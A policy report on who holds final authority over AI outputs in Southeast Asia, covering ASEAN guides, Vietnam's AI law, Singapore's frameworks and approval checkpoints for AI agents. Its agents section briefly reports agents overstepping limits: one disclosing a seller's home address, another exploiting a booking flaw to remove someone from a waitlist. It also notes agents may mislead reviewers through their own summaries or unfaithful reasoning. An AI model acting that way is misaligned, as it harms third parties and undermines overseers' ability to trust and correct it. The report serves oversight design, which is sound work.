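# Human oversight and final authority in Southeast Asian AI governance

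## Finding which rules apply and how far they bind

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements people use to approve, supervise, stop or correct what an AI system does. For example, a bank may let software score loan applications but leave each refusal to a loan officer, and a hospital may let software flag suspicious scans but leave the diagnosis to a doctor. The loan officer and the doctor then have final authority, which is the power of a named person or body to decide whether an AI output takes effect.

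No single law assigns that power across Southeast Asia. Governments, sector regulators and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have produced statutes, guides, declarations and drafts, many with similar wording about keeping humans in charge. Some create legal duties, while others are soft law, official guidance that carries no legal penalty of its own. Anyone who has to build or judge an oversight arrangement first needs to sort these documents by legal force.

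### A regional body that does not legislate

ASEAN was founded on 8 August 1967 and has its secretariat in Jakarta. The January 2026 reprint of the ASEAN Charter (ASEAN, 2007) lists eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. According to ASEAN's *Forging a New Era* (2025), Timor-Leste, the newest member, applied in 2011, received agreement in principle in 2022 and joined on 26 October 2025, when the leaders signed the declaration of admission. Older documents, including the regional guide on AI, count ten members.

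The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007), ASEAN's basic treaty, sets up an inter-governmental organisation. Under Article 20, its members decide by consultation and consensus. If they cannot agree, the ASEAN Summit of heads of state or government may choose another way to make that particular decision. Members also commit to not interfering in one another's internal affairs. No ASEAN body can pass a law that applies directly to a company or ministry inside a member state, as a European Union regulation does. Under Article 5, each member takes the necessary measures itself, including domestic legislation. A provision in an ASEAN document therefore applies to a bank in Jakarta only if Indonesian authorities turn it into a rule, or if the bank adopts it by choice or by contract.

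Enforcement follows the same process. Serious breaches of the Charter go to the Summit, as do disputes that other procedures have failed to settle. Those articles do not exclude the government at fault from the meeting.

Members can still bind themselves by treaty. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that ministers signed ASEAN's first standalone binding agreement on the digital economy on 14 November 2026. The agreement sets common rules on data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, and enters into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027. Cepeda mentions no duty of human oversight. Members that are ready may start on particular projects while others join later, which Article 21 of the Charter already allows. Even a binding regional agreement may therefore take effect at different speeds in different countries, and a deployer (an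 organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a bank or a ministry) would still have to look to national law for its own duties.

### Three degrees of involvement, four powers

The common vocabulary comes from the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics that ASEAN issued in 2024. It distinguishes three degrees of human involvement.

Human-in-the-loop means the AI system only recommends, and a person makes each decision. ASEAN's example is a doctor who receives a predicted condition from the software but makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment. Human-over-the-loop means the system acts while a person supervises and can take over, as when a driver keeps hands on the wheel and eyes on the road while the car steers. Human-out-of-the-loop means the system decides and acts without a person involved in the individual case, as when a shopping site recommends products. ASEAN advises organisations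 to choose among the three according to how likely and how severe the harm could be.

These labels describe how a system works on an ordinary day. They leave open a good deal of what people mean when they call for "oversight", because that word covers at least four different powers, and different people can hold them. Take a bank whose software decides on small loans:

- A loan officer confirms or rejects each proposed refusal before the customer hears of it. This is approval of an output before it takes effect.
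- An operations manager notices at noon that the software is refusing everyone from one district, and switches it off. This is the power to stop a system while it runs.
- A complaints panel finds that the bank wrongly refused a customer last week, and withdraws the refusal. This is the power to reverse a decision afterwards.
- A public authority orders the bank to take the software out of use until it has corrected the fault. This is a regulator's power of suspension.

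The powers to refuse, stop or reverse an AI output are all kinds of veto, but a bank can have any one of them without the others. A loan officer who can overrule the software's refusal of one applicant often has no authority to switch the software off. A manager may be able to switch it off, but doing so leaves its earlier refusals in place.

Approval normally belongs to someone at the deployer who is competent to make the decision unaided. In public administration, the law may name that person. Article 27 of Vietnam's AI statute, as translated in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), leaves decision-makers in state bodies responsible for reviewing and using what an AI system produces. This kind of approval is easily confused with approval of a product. ASEAN's Guide includes a case on the Singapore government's procedure for products built on large language models. A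 development team may experiment freely, but needs the consent of a central AI workgroup before testing with outside users and again before full release. The workgroup decides whether the product may go into service but does not see the individual answers it later gives, so the workgroup's consent cannot replace a person who checks those answers.

Stopping a running system requires technical access as well as authority. The person monitoring the system at the deployer is the natural choice to hold that power, but if the provider (the organisation that puts the system on the market or into use under its own name) runs the software on its own servers, only the provider may be able to stop it. Vietnam's statute requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee and intervene, and requires deployers to preserve that ability during use. (A high-risk system is one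 that a law or guide singles out for stricter duties; the criteria differ between instruments.) After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system. Outside Vietnam, a deployer would be wise to settle in the contract who can stop what, and how quickly.

The power to reverse a decision may lie with the deployer's review staff, a senior official or a court, depending on national law. The affected person can request a reversal but cannot order one. This power also depends the most on the facts of the case, since a bank can withdraw a refusal but a hospital cannot undo an operation. ASEAN accordingly includes the reversibility of harm and people's ability to obtain recourse among the factors an organisation may weigh when assessing risk.

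Vietnam's statute gives regulators several legal grounds for suspending an AI system, while ASEAN has no comparable power. According to VGP's text, the competent authority may order a temporary suspension when an inspection finds discrepancies or dishonest declarations about a system. It may require suspension or recall after a serious incident. For systems already in use when the law took effect, it may request suspension or termination if it finds a risk of serious harm.

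ASEAN's and Vietnam's terms for human oversight do not fully match. ASEAN describes human-out-of-the-loop systems as having full control "without the option of human override", while Vietnam's law lists among its basic principles that humans can intervene in all decisions and actions of AI systems. A recommendation engine that nobody monitors case by case can probably satisfy both, provided somebody can correct it or turn it off. A system with no override would match ASEAN's description but be hard to reconcile with the Vietnamese principle. For a product offered in both Vietnam and other ASEAN countries, it is therefore safer to read "out of the loop" as meaning only that no human oversees individual cases.

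### The instruments by legal force

*AI rules in South-east Asia* (Feliren, 2026) sorts the region's mandatory rules into data protection laws, new AI regulations and industry-specific rules. There is more voluntary material, and it is often easier to find. It includes the 2024 Guide and an expanded 2025 edition, which Crowell & Moring's *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* attributes to ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance. It also includes the Hanoi Digital Declaration, which ASEAN's digital ministers adopted on 16 January 2026 (ASEAN, 2026). The ministers committed to closer cooperation on AI, but the declaration is not a treaty and has no date of entry into force.

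| Kind of instrument | Examples | Force in December 2026 | What it means for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional guides and declarations | ASEAN Guide (2024) and its expanded edition (2025); Hanoi Digital Declaration (2026) | Voluntary | Shared terms and advice on human involvement |
| Regional treaty | Digital Economy Framework Agreement | Signed, not yet in force; will bind states | Duties for companies and agencies have to come through national law |
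| Singapore's model frameworks | Model AI Governance Framework, second edition (2020) | Voluntary, beside binding general and sector law | Good practice; the binding duties lie in the other laws |
| AI statute | Vietnam's Law 134/2025/QH15 | In force since 1 March 2026, with grace periods for older systems | A legal duty to keep human oversight and intervention possible |
| Bills and draft regulations | Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, the Philippines | None until adoption | A sign of duties to come |
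| Data protection law | Malaysia (2010), the Philippines (2012), Singapore (2012), Thailand (2019), Indonesia (2022), Vietnam (2025, in place of a 2023 decree) | Binding within each law's scope | Duties wherever a system handles personal data, with or without an AI law |
| Sector rules | Banking, health | Binding or advisory, depending on the instrument | Often the most specific demands on who decides |

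A document's verbs do not reliably show whether it is legally binding. Adoption of ASEAN's Guide is voluntary, and by its own terms the Guide does not replace any existing or future law. Yet some of its sentences could be mistaken for law if read alone, such as those saying that deployers "should be accountable for decisions made by AI systems" and that there "needs to be" human accountability and control. The ASEAN Magazine's *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest* (2024) presents the Guide's voluntary status as attractive to business because it leaves the details of implementation to companies and local regulators. The Guide may still gain force indirectly, since ASEAN encourages governments to consult it when they make policy, and a customer can write its recommendations into a contract.

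A binding statute can also contain voluntary provisions. Vietnam's law encourages organisations in general to apply its national ethical framework, and makes compliance a responsibility only where AI is used in state management or public services. Many of the law's articles also leave the detail to government regulations, so a compliance officer has to read those alongside the statute. VGP, the Vietnamese government's news portal, marks its English translation "For reference only", so a dispute over wording will need the Vietnamese text.

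Suppose a company in Singapore sells a system for sorting emergency patients to a hospital in Hanoi. Singapore's model framework and the ASEAN Guide are both voluntary. Vietnam's statute binds the company because it covers foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. Under the statute, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. If the system counts as high-risk, the company needs a legal contact point in Vietnam. Vietnamese data protection law also applies to the patient records, and health rules may add more duties. If the hospital was already using the system before 1 March 2026, both have eighteen months from that date to comply with the statute, although the authority can intervene sooner if it finds a risk of serious harm. Careful work under the Singapore framework would probably make compliance easier, but it would not fulfil any of the Vietnamese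 duties.

### Five states with little law on AI

Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste give deployers much less guidance. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a brief from the regional research institute ERIA, counted only six member states with an explicit AI strategy, and a strategy is a plan, not a rule. None of the data protection laws cited as examples in ASEAN's Guide come from these five countries.

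That list was not meant to be complete, so a country's absence from it proves little. Laos has had a Law on Electronic Data Protection since 2017, and Brunei issued a Personal Data Protection Order in 2025. Cambodia's 2019 e-commerce law includes a data protection provision, Myanmar added provisions on personal data to its Electronic Transactions Law in 2021, and Timor-Leste's constitution protects personal data. These provisions all concern data, and none is a general law on who must approve or stop an AI system. The five states' common reference on that question is ASEAN's voluntary material. A deployer there has to create powers of approval, stopping and reversal through its own rules and contracts, and should check banking, telecommunications and licensing law before assuming that no regulator can suspend its system.

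### Defence and security

Military AI falls largely outside these instruments. ASEAN limits its Guide to "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". This wording could either include dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses, or exclude them along with military ones. The Guide is voluntary, so it makes little legal difference which reading is correct.

The exclusion matters more in Vietnam. Article 1 of the statute, in VGP's translation, excludes AI activities "dedicated solely to national defense, security, and cipher purposes", where "cipher" refers to cryptography. A facial recognition system that an agency uses only for state security therefore appears to be outside the law, including its duty to keep human intervention possible. If the agency also uses the system to check identities for ordinary public services, the system is no longer "solely" for security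 and the exclusion doesn't fit. An auditor who is told that a system is exempt should ask for every use of it, since one civilian use may be enough to make the duties apply.

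## Choosing how much human involvement a system needs

A rule that people must stay in control does not specify whether a person should approve every output or only watch for problems. The 2024 ASEAN Guide sets out a method for deciding this based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The method also produces a written record of the reasons, which helps a deployer justify its choice to a customer, a regulator or a court.

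### From Singapore's framework to the regional Guide

Singapore's data protection regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), published the core of the method in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019). That first edition already had the three degrees of involvement and a matrix of the probability and severity of harm. Supervision, or human-over-the-loop, meant little more than adjusting settings, and the example was a driver who changes the route on a GPS navigator because of congestion. The framework listed reversibility only among the reasons for letting customers opt out of an AI service or for telling them how a decision affects them.

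The second edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) described the supervisor as someone who can take over when the model fails or encounters an unexpected situation. In a footnote, it added three considerations: whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it is reversible (and whether the affected person can obtain recourse), and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful in practice.

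ASEAN adopted most of this, in places word for word, and moved the footnote into the main text. It added three tiers of risk (minimal, medium and high), a general recommendation to use human-in-the-loop where harm is both severe and probable, and a warning about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It also asks how much weight the output carries in the decision, since a score may be the only input or one of a dozen.

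ASEAN's definition of human-in-the-loop drops the condition in Singapore's PDPC definition that no decision takes effect without "affirmative actions by the human", such as a command to proceed. ASEAN requires only that humans have full control and that the AI supplies recommendations. Suppose a bank's software sends out a loan refusal unless an officer objects within an hour. This is not human-in-the-loop under Singapore's definition, because the officer's silence is enough to refuse the loan, but the bank could at least argue that it meets ASEAN's. A deployer who wants to be able to defend the label in an audit should keep the Singapore condition.

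### The method step by step

The deployer begins with its objective, such as more consistent decisions or lower costs, and weighs it against the risks. The objective affects what counts as harm. A hospital might use the same model to shorten queues or to catch heart attacks that doctors miss, and missing a case is a much worse failure in the second use. ASEAN also asks deployers to consider local norms, since a product or topic may be acceptable in one country and offensive in another. A company that operates across the region may therefore have to rate the same system several times.

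The rating depends on how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how likely it is. Relevant factors include people's lives and livelihoods, the integrity of markets, privacy, and how long the harm would last. ASEAN encourages special consideration for vulnerable and marginalised people. Some harms appear only at scale, as when so many investors follow the same stock-picking software that the market becomes more volatile. There are no numerical thresholds. Each sector decides how to define and calculate harm, so two banks could, in good faith, rate the same software differently.

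The next factors to consider are reversibility and feasibility. Lighter human involvement is easier to defend when the deployer can undo a mistake, but only if the affected person finds out about the mistake and can contest it.

The deployer then chooses the degree of human involvement. A system with low severity and low probability of harm may run with minimal human intervention, though the deployer must still give users information about it. Medium-risk systems need either full or supervisory human control, depending on the system and the industry. High-risk systems need tight control. If the deployer chooses a human-in-the-loop approach, the reviewer must understand what drives the output and take the time to assess it, because otherwise the human involvement is only nominal.

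ASEAN supplies a worksheet for documentation, adapted from a Singapore self-assessment guide. Four of its questions concern human involvement: the probability and severity of harm, how much human involvement is appropriate, how to find and reduce risks after launch, and, for safety-critical systems, how staff can take control or the system can safely disengage. None of the four covers who holds final authority, so the deployer should add that person's name. Whatever the degree of human involvement, the deployer should also log the behaviour of the system and its users for later audits.

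The last step is ongoing review. The worksheet suggests performance indicators that alert staff when the system deteriorates, and response plans for when risk controls fail. A rating can also become outdated even if the software stays the same. The 2019 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* gives the example of an online shop that lets software recommend food without human involvement, because a poor suggestion does little harm. If the software keeps promoting sugary drinks to the same customers while public concern about diabetes grows, the shop should reconsider the rating.

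### Rare but grave harm

The Guide's wording is inconsistent where the choice is hardest. It places systems with "high severity of harm and/or high probability of harm" in the high-risk tier, but recommends human-in-the-loop for systems with "high severity and probability of harm". In two of the matrix's four boxes, only severity or only probability is high, so systems there are in the high-risk tier but outside the human-in-the-loop recommendation.

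| Severity of harm | Probability of harm | Risk tier | Covered by the human-in-the-loop recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Minimal | No |
| Low | High | High | No |
| High | Low | High | No |
| High | High | High | Yes |

On a literal reading, three of the four boxes are high-risk and the fourth is minimal, so the deployer has to add a medium-risk band. A shopping site that often recommends unwanted products would also be high-risk, even though ASEAN gives recommendation software as its example of human-out-of-the-loop. PDPC also arrives at human-out-of-the-loop for its online shop, whether the probability of a bad suggestion is high or low. Frequent trivial errors therefore do not seem to require a person to approve each output.

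The serious problem is systems that could cause severe harm but are unlikely to do so. The high-risk tier calls for enough human control to prevent a system from making dangerous decisions independently. This suggests that a person should approve outputs before they take effect, or at least be able to step in before harm occurs. The recommendation on human-in-the-loop does not cover these systems.

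Multiplying probability by severity is not enough to decide how much human involvement a system needs. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person both give an expected toll of 0.001 deaths. But an operator may learn from a series of smaller accidents and correct the system, whereas the larger danger may go unnoticed until the catastrophe happens. PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a short summary of the framework, combines severity and probability on one scale from low to high, where a rare but grave harm has no obvious place.

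One argument against requiring approval in every such case is that people may stop checking carefully. ASEAN warns that a reviewer who gets used to a highly accurate system may click "approve" on the occasional error. If so, approval is least effective for the systems that fail least often. The most workable reading is probably to use severity and irreversibility to decide whether a person must approve, and probability to decide where that person looks most closely. The worksheet already suggests one way to do this, by having the system flag low-confidence outputs for human review.

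### The matrix applied to a hospital

The following example applies assumed numbers to ASEAN's case of software that predicts medical conditions. A hospital uses the software on 10,000 patients a year who arrive with chest pain, 200 of whom are having a heart attack. The software misses 5 per cent of the heart attacks (10 patients) and raises a false alarm for 8 per cent of the other 9,800 patients (784). The hospital calls harm severe if it means death or lasting injury, and probable if it affects more than one patient in a hundred.

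A false alarm is probable but low in severity, since the patient has a blood test and waits a few hours. A missed heart attack is high in severity because it may kill, but low in probability because it affects only one patient in a thousand. The software therefore falls into both of the disputed boxes. The recommendation on human-in-the-loop covers neither error, even though ASEAN chose medicine to illustrate it. Severity presumably takes priority in medicine, and the Guide assumes a lower threshold for severity in healthcare than in online shopping.

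The rating also depends on whether the hospital measures probability per patient or per year. The software is unlikely to miss a heart attack in any one patient, but if it is expected to miss ten a year, it is almost certain to miss at least one, which moves it to the box where both severity and probability are high. ASEAN does not specify which measure to use, though its question about how many people a system could affect supports using the yearly total. The hospital should record its choice on the worksheet, and an auditor should check that the hospital did not choose the measure because it made the risk look small.

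Reversibility and feasibility both make human-in-the-loop the right choice for the decision to discharge a patient. The hospital cannot undo the death of a patient it sent home, and a doctor sees every patient anyway. Human-over-the-loop is enough for the blood test, because an unnecessary test can be cancelled. The software orders the test, and a nurse watches the orders and steps in when needed.

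Where the hospital places the doctor's review matters as much as what the oversight is called. The software flags 974 patients, of whom 190 are having a heart attack, and clears 9,026, of whom ten are. If doctors spend five extra minutes on each flagged patient, the review takes about 81 hours a year and can correct false alarms, which do little harm, but it cannot catch the ten missed heart attacks. Spending five extra minutes on every patient would cover those ten as well, but would take about 833 hours.

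### Systems too fast for approval

ASEAN concedes that human-in-the-loop is unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. This is hard to dispute, since nobody can approve orders that software places within milliseconds, and a passenger who had to approve every turn of the wheel would in effect be driving. But both kinds of system can do severe harm, so the concession removes human approval in cases where the matrix might otherwise require it.

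The concession covers only the approval of individual actions. A trading firm can still cap the software's positions before the market opens, have it halt at a set loss and give a named person the power to switch it off. ASEAN's definition of human-over-the-loop includes changing a system's parameters while it runs. For safety-critical systems, PDPC advises that a person should be able to take control, or that the system should shut down safely where human control is not possible.

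The Guide has no specific rule for systems that could cause grave harm before any supervisor could react. PDPC advises organisations to consider alternatives without AI where the cost of using it ethically outweighs the expected benefits, and ASEAN's worksheet includes a similar comparison. Not automating the decision should be one of the options, although neither matrix includes it.

Deployers can also make human review infeasible through their own choices. A bank that promises loan decisions within ten seconds makes human review impossible, but lending doesn't require that speed. An auditor who is told that human review is infeasible should ask whether the time limit comes from the task or from a business decision.

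Grab, the Singapore ride-hailing company, has one of the better-documented claims that human review is infeasible. According to PDPC, its software matches drivers and passengers more than 5,000 times a minute. If a person spent ten seconds checking each match, the work would occupy over 800 people at any moment. Grab chose a human-out-of-the-loop approach partly because of this speed and partly because it judged that a poor match often does little or no harm to life. The volume alone would have been a weak reason to remove human review.

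### What organisations have done with the method

The Singapore material gives the clearest reasoning for matching human involvement to risk. Suade Labs, whose software helps financial institutions comply with regulation, chose human-in-the-loop because interpreting the results takes expert knowledge and a wrong recommendation could be costly. For tuning the model it chose human-over-the-loop, because some users prefer false alarms to missed items and others prefer the reverse. One product can thus have different degrees of human involvement for different kinds of decision. Computer Weekly reports that DBS, a Singapore bank, considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and chose human-over-the-loop.

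The labels are not always reliable. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* of 2019 discusses a hospital bill estimator from the start-up UCARE.AI as a "human-out-of-the-loop" system, a category it defines as having no human override. But its case study of the estimator describes a manual override for shutting the algorithms down. Auditors of such a system should ask what staff can do and give the label little weight.

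Six cases in Annex B of the ASEAN Guide are meant to show its advice in practice. None specifies a degree of human involvement, so the reader has to infer it from what people do in each case.

Gojek, an Indonesian platform for transport, deliveries and payments, uses software to distribute discounts. Campaign managers set the discount types and budgets, and data scientists retrain the model weekly. The case mentions no approval of individual discounts. Oversight looks human-over-the-loop for the campaign and human-out-of-the-loop for each customer. This is reasonable when the worst likely outcome is a missed discount.

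UCARE.AI puts its models through heavy checking before release. Two lead data scientists develop models for the same problem, medical advisers assess the outputs for accuracy, and the client tests the model blind before approving it. These steps approve the product as a whole. The case describes no one who checks each patient's estimate, although the company puts the accuracy of its predictions at 82 per cent. Clients can raise concerns about a prediction, which offers some protection if they notice the error.

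The Singapore education ministry's learning system comes closest to a clear example of human-over-the-loop oversight. It recommends lessons and practice questions to each student. Teachers follow progress on a dashboard, intervene where necessary and add their own recommendations, while the team in charge receives monthly reports on the models' accuracy. The case includes no figures on how often teachers intervene, so it is weak evidence that their supervision changes what students see.

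The other three cases describe how risk is rated more than how people are involved. Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate, assesses risk before development and again before deployment. The professional services firm EY sorts its models into high, medium and low risk and adjusts oversight accordingly. Singapore's government rates the risk of its products built on language models by task and audience. It treats factual retrieval as riskier than help with wording, and public use as riskier than internal use. Its main example of a safeguard is a technical one, testing against hostile prompts. None of the three cases specifies which risk tier requires a person to approve an output, which is the step where deployers most need a precedent.

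### Accountability, and the 2025 guide to generative AI

A deployer that chooses less human involvement remains just as responsible for the system. ASEAN's accountability principle covers even decisions that no person saw. It also calls for clear reporting lines and for organisations to at least document and correct errors. If an outside developer built the system, the deployer should use the contract to allocate liability and secure the information its reviewers need.

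The 2024 Guide covers "traditional" AI, which mostly predicts, classifies or recommends. ASEAN's expanded 2025 guide covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It is written for policymakers and keeps the 2024 definitions and practices unless it specifies otherwise, so the matrix and the three degrees of human involvement still apply.

The ASEAN document's main addition on accountability is shared responsibility. A chatbot may combine one company's model, another's servers and a third's application, and control can shift between developers, deployers and users. ASEAN cites the example of cloud computing, where providers and customers divide their duties in advance and measure performance against agreed standards. For now this is a proposal for discussion, with suggested forums that might lead to a voluntary framework, and the document does not assign duties to particular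 parties.

The expanded guide covers oversight in less detail. Its recommendations on accountability and deployment contain no test for when a person should approve generated content. They list human moderation and continuous monitoring among good practices, but don't specify what a moderator may block or when. The old matrix is a poor fit for chatbots, because the same chatbot can correct a letter and answer a question about drug doses. Rating each use separately, much as Singapore's government does with task and audience, is more informative than rating the model once.

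The expanded guide also describes AI that pursues goals without human oversight as a longer-term concern. That already looks dated for AI agents, which plan and act over several steps. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists separate Singapore guidelines for them.

### The burden on small firms

Kristina Fong, an economist at the Singapore research institute ISEAS, welcomes the Guide's emphasis on human control but doubts that every firm can afford it. She argues in *From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024) that following the Guide may require technical, risk and compliance teams. Small firms spend less on compliance in total than large firms but more per head, partly because they may have to hire outside consultants. This could widen the gap between firms that can use AI safely and firms that cannot.

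Staff may be scarce even where money is available. Fong cites an estimated worldwide shortage of four million cybersecurity professionals, 2.7 million of them in the Asia-Pacific, and a survey in which 41 per cent of open privacy positions took more than three months to fill. These figures cover security and privacy specialists, so they are only indirect evidence about the doctors, loan officers and teachers who would do most of the reviewing. Fong suggests phasing in safeguards by level of risk, and helping small firms with temporary tax breaks or matching grants for training.

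ASEAN anticipated part of the objection in the Guide, which acknowledges that a central, multi-disciplinary governing body may be too onerous for smaller companies and advises them to concentrate on the risks that such a body would manage. A small firm can therefore do without the committee, but this advice concerns the governance structure. Using a system in a smaller firm does not make it less dangerous to the person affected. A clinic that uses the heart attack software needs a doctor to make the decision just as a large hospital does.

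Assessing the risk, testing the software and continuing to check it burden the clinic more than that doctor's time does, because this work is fixed and harder to reduce, while the doctor's time varies with the number of patients. With 500 chest-pain patients a year, five extra minutes each come to about 42 hours. On the same assumptions, the clinic would see ten heart attacks a year and the software would miss one about every two years, far too few for the clinic to measure the error rate itself. It would have to rely on the developer's figures or pool its results with other clinics, and it should decide which before it starts using the software.

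## Setting approval points for AI agents

The chest-pain software produces one result per patient, so the doctor has an obvious moment to check it. An AI agent takes many steps, any of which may need checking. To settle a supplier's invoice, it may read an email, look up a contract, change the supplier's bank details and send the money. A mistake at any step can cause a loss before anyone sees the outcome. The deployer therefore has to choose approval checkpoints, where the agent must wait for a person's consent.

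Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) offers a method for choosing approval points in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It published version 1.0 on 22 January 2026 and an expanded version 1.5 on 20 May. Both versions are voluntary and extend Singapore's 2020 framework to agents built on language models. At the launch, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, admitted that the text was less complete than the government wanted, but thought it better to state some expectations than none, according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026).

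### Why a person cannot approve every action

IMDA concedes that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". If an agent handles 200 tasks a day and takes 30 steps per task, spending ten seconds reviewing each of the 6,000 steps would take nearly 17 hours, and ten seconds is too short to check much. Hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem, because IMDA expects continuous approval to cause alert fatigue and automation bias.

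When the only approval comes at the end, the reviewer can also miss errors made in earlier steps. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much. Someone who sees only the final order has little reason to reject it, because it matches the figure. Checkpoints work best where errors are likely to occur or just before their effects become hard to undo.

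### Limiting the agent before supervising it

Before setting any checkpoints under IMDA's procedure, the deployer considers whether an agent suits the task, since software with fixed steps may do it more predictably. The possible harm depends on how much error the task can tolerate, what data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change anything or only read, and whether people can reverse its changes. Errors become more likely when the task is complex, when the agent plans its own steps and when it reads untrusted material such as web pages.

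The deployer then sets two limits separately. The agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Its autonomy is how freely it decides how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved. A coding agent that can read any file but change none has a small action-space, even if it chooses which files to open. Another agent that can browse the web and rewrite files, but needs a person's approval at each step, has a large action-space and little autonomy.

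It makes sense to limit what an agent can do before deciding which of its actions need approval. An agent without write access to the payroll cannot change a salary, however badly it reasons, whereas an approval checkpoint works only if the supervisor pays attention. IMDA therefore prefers access controls that block a tool over written instructions not to use it. Agents that operate a computer and browser as a person would are harder to limit this way, because they do not rely on specifically defined tools.

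IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more permission than they hold themselves. Under this rule, a clerk who may pay up to S$2,000 cannot authorise an agent to pay S$5,000. The deployer should record each delegation.

The rule is harder to apply when one agent serves several people. Suppose a clerk may add suppliers but not pay them, and a manager may pay suppliers but not add them. An agent that acts for both could add a false supplier and pay it, even though neither person gave it permissions beyond their own. Companies often separate these tasks to prevent fraud, so the deployer should also check the agent's combined permissions. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty with agents that act for several users.

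In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested such boundaries on an internal agent at the property company City Developments. It logged in through accounts with restricted access, asked increasingly indirect questions about areas closed to those accounts, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

### Four levels of involvement

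IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement, adapted from work at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They overlap with the three degrees in the ASEAN Guide but do not match them one to one.

| IMDA's level | When the agent needs approval | Closest degree in the ASEAN Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | Human-in-the-loop |
| Agent and human collaborate | At significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment | Human-in-the-loop at those steps, human-over-the-loop between them |
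| Agent operates, human approves | At critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount | Human-in-the-loop at those steps; elsewhere it depends on whether anyone is watching |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though people may audit its actions afterwards | Human-out-of-the-loop, unless the observer can take over |

For the last level, IMDA mentions only the possibility of a later audit, although the word "observes" suggests someone watching the agent work and ready to stop it. An auditor may discover a wrong payment too late to get the money back. A deployer that chooses this level should record who, if anyone, can stop the agent while it works.

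One agent can also work under several levels of human oversight. It might draft a contract with a lawyer's approval at every step, file the signed copy on its own, and wait for consent before sending it to the other party.

### When the agent must stop, and what the person sees

IMDA suggests four triggers for human approval:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in medicine or law, or doing anything that may create liability.
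- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- Atypical behaviour, as when an agent opens a database outside its work or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount. These come on top of the organisation's own limits.

The deployer can list high-stakes and irreversible actions in advance. Atypical behaviour is harder to catch, because monitoring software has to compare each action with the agent's normal pattern, and a new agent has no history from which to establish one.

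*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes two incidents that would have tested these triggers in different ways. In Canada, Meta's Muse agent shared an online seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to turn up without the seller's knowledge. Requiring approval before the agent sent messages could have prevented this. In Australia, an agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. Few deployers would call a gym booking high-stakes or irreversible. The trigger for atypical behaviour might have caught the removal, but only if someone had classed changes to other people's bookings as abnormal.

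IMDA advises deployers to keep approval requests short and give context, without long logs or raw data. The person can approve or reject a simple action, but for a complicated plan it may be more useful to let them edit the plan before the agent proceeds. Version 1.5 adds that the request should make the risk clear, and that deployers can require written reasons before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action.

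A useful approval request might show that a payment of S$8,400 is going to a supplier who usually bills about S$3,500 and whose bank details changed on Monday. Those facts should come from the company's records, because an agent that writes the summary may leave out the detail that would have led the reviewer to refuse. IMDA also warns that a model's displayed reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

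### Who does what

IMDA illustrates how an organisation might divide the work among four groups. Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the procedure for escalating problems. Product teams design the controls, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it. Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and attack the system to find its weaknesses. Users follow the policies, attend training and report faults.

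Like ASEAN's worksheet, this scheme leaves open who has final authority. In PwC Singapore's more specific case study, of an agent that drafts research for internal reports, the use case owner is accountable for having suitable oversight in place, and subject specialists review and approve the drafts. Other deployers should likewise name an approver for each checkpoint, and a deputy to cover absences.

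An agent bought from an outside vendor complicates this division because it may be hard to observe or control. In addition to contract terms, IMDA advises deployers to ask for features such as logs of the agent's tool use. If the vendor cannot provide them, the deployer should narrow the agent's task or look for another product.

### A payments agent

The following example uses assumed numbers. A distributor lets an agent pay 400 supplier invoices a day and sets these checkpoints:

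| Trigger | Rule | Payments that meet the rule | Additional approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | More than S$5,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Atypical | New supplier, changed bank details, or more than twice the supplier's median invoice | 15 | 10 |
| User-defined | Any advertising invoice, at the marketing head's request | 8 | 5 |
| Total | | | 45 |

The last column leaves out payments that an earlier rule already covers. At three minutes each, the 45 approvals take two and a quarter hours a day. Approving all 400 payments with the same care would take 20 hours. If the company lowered the threshold to S$1,000 and 120 payments exceeded it, the approvals would take at least six hours, most of one employee's day.

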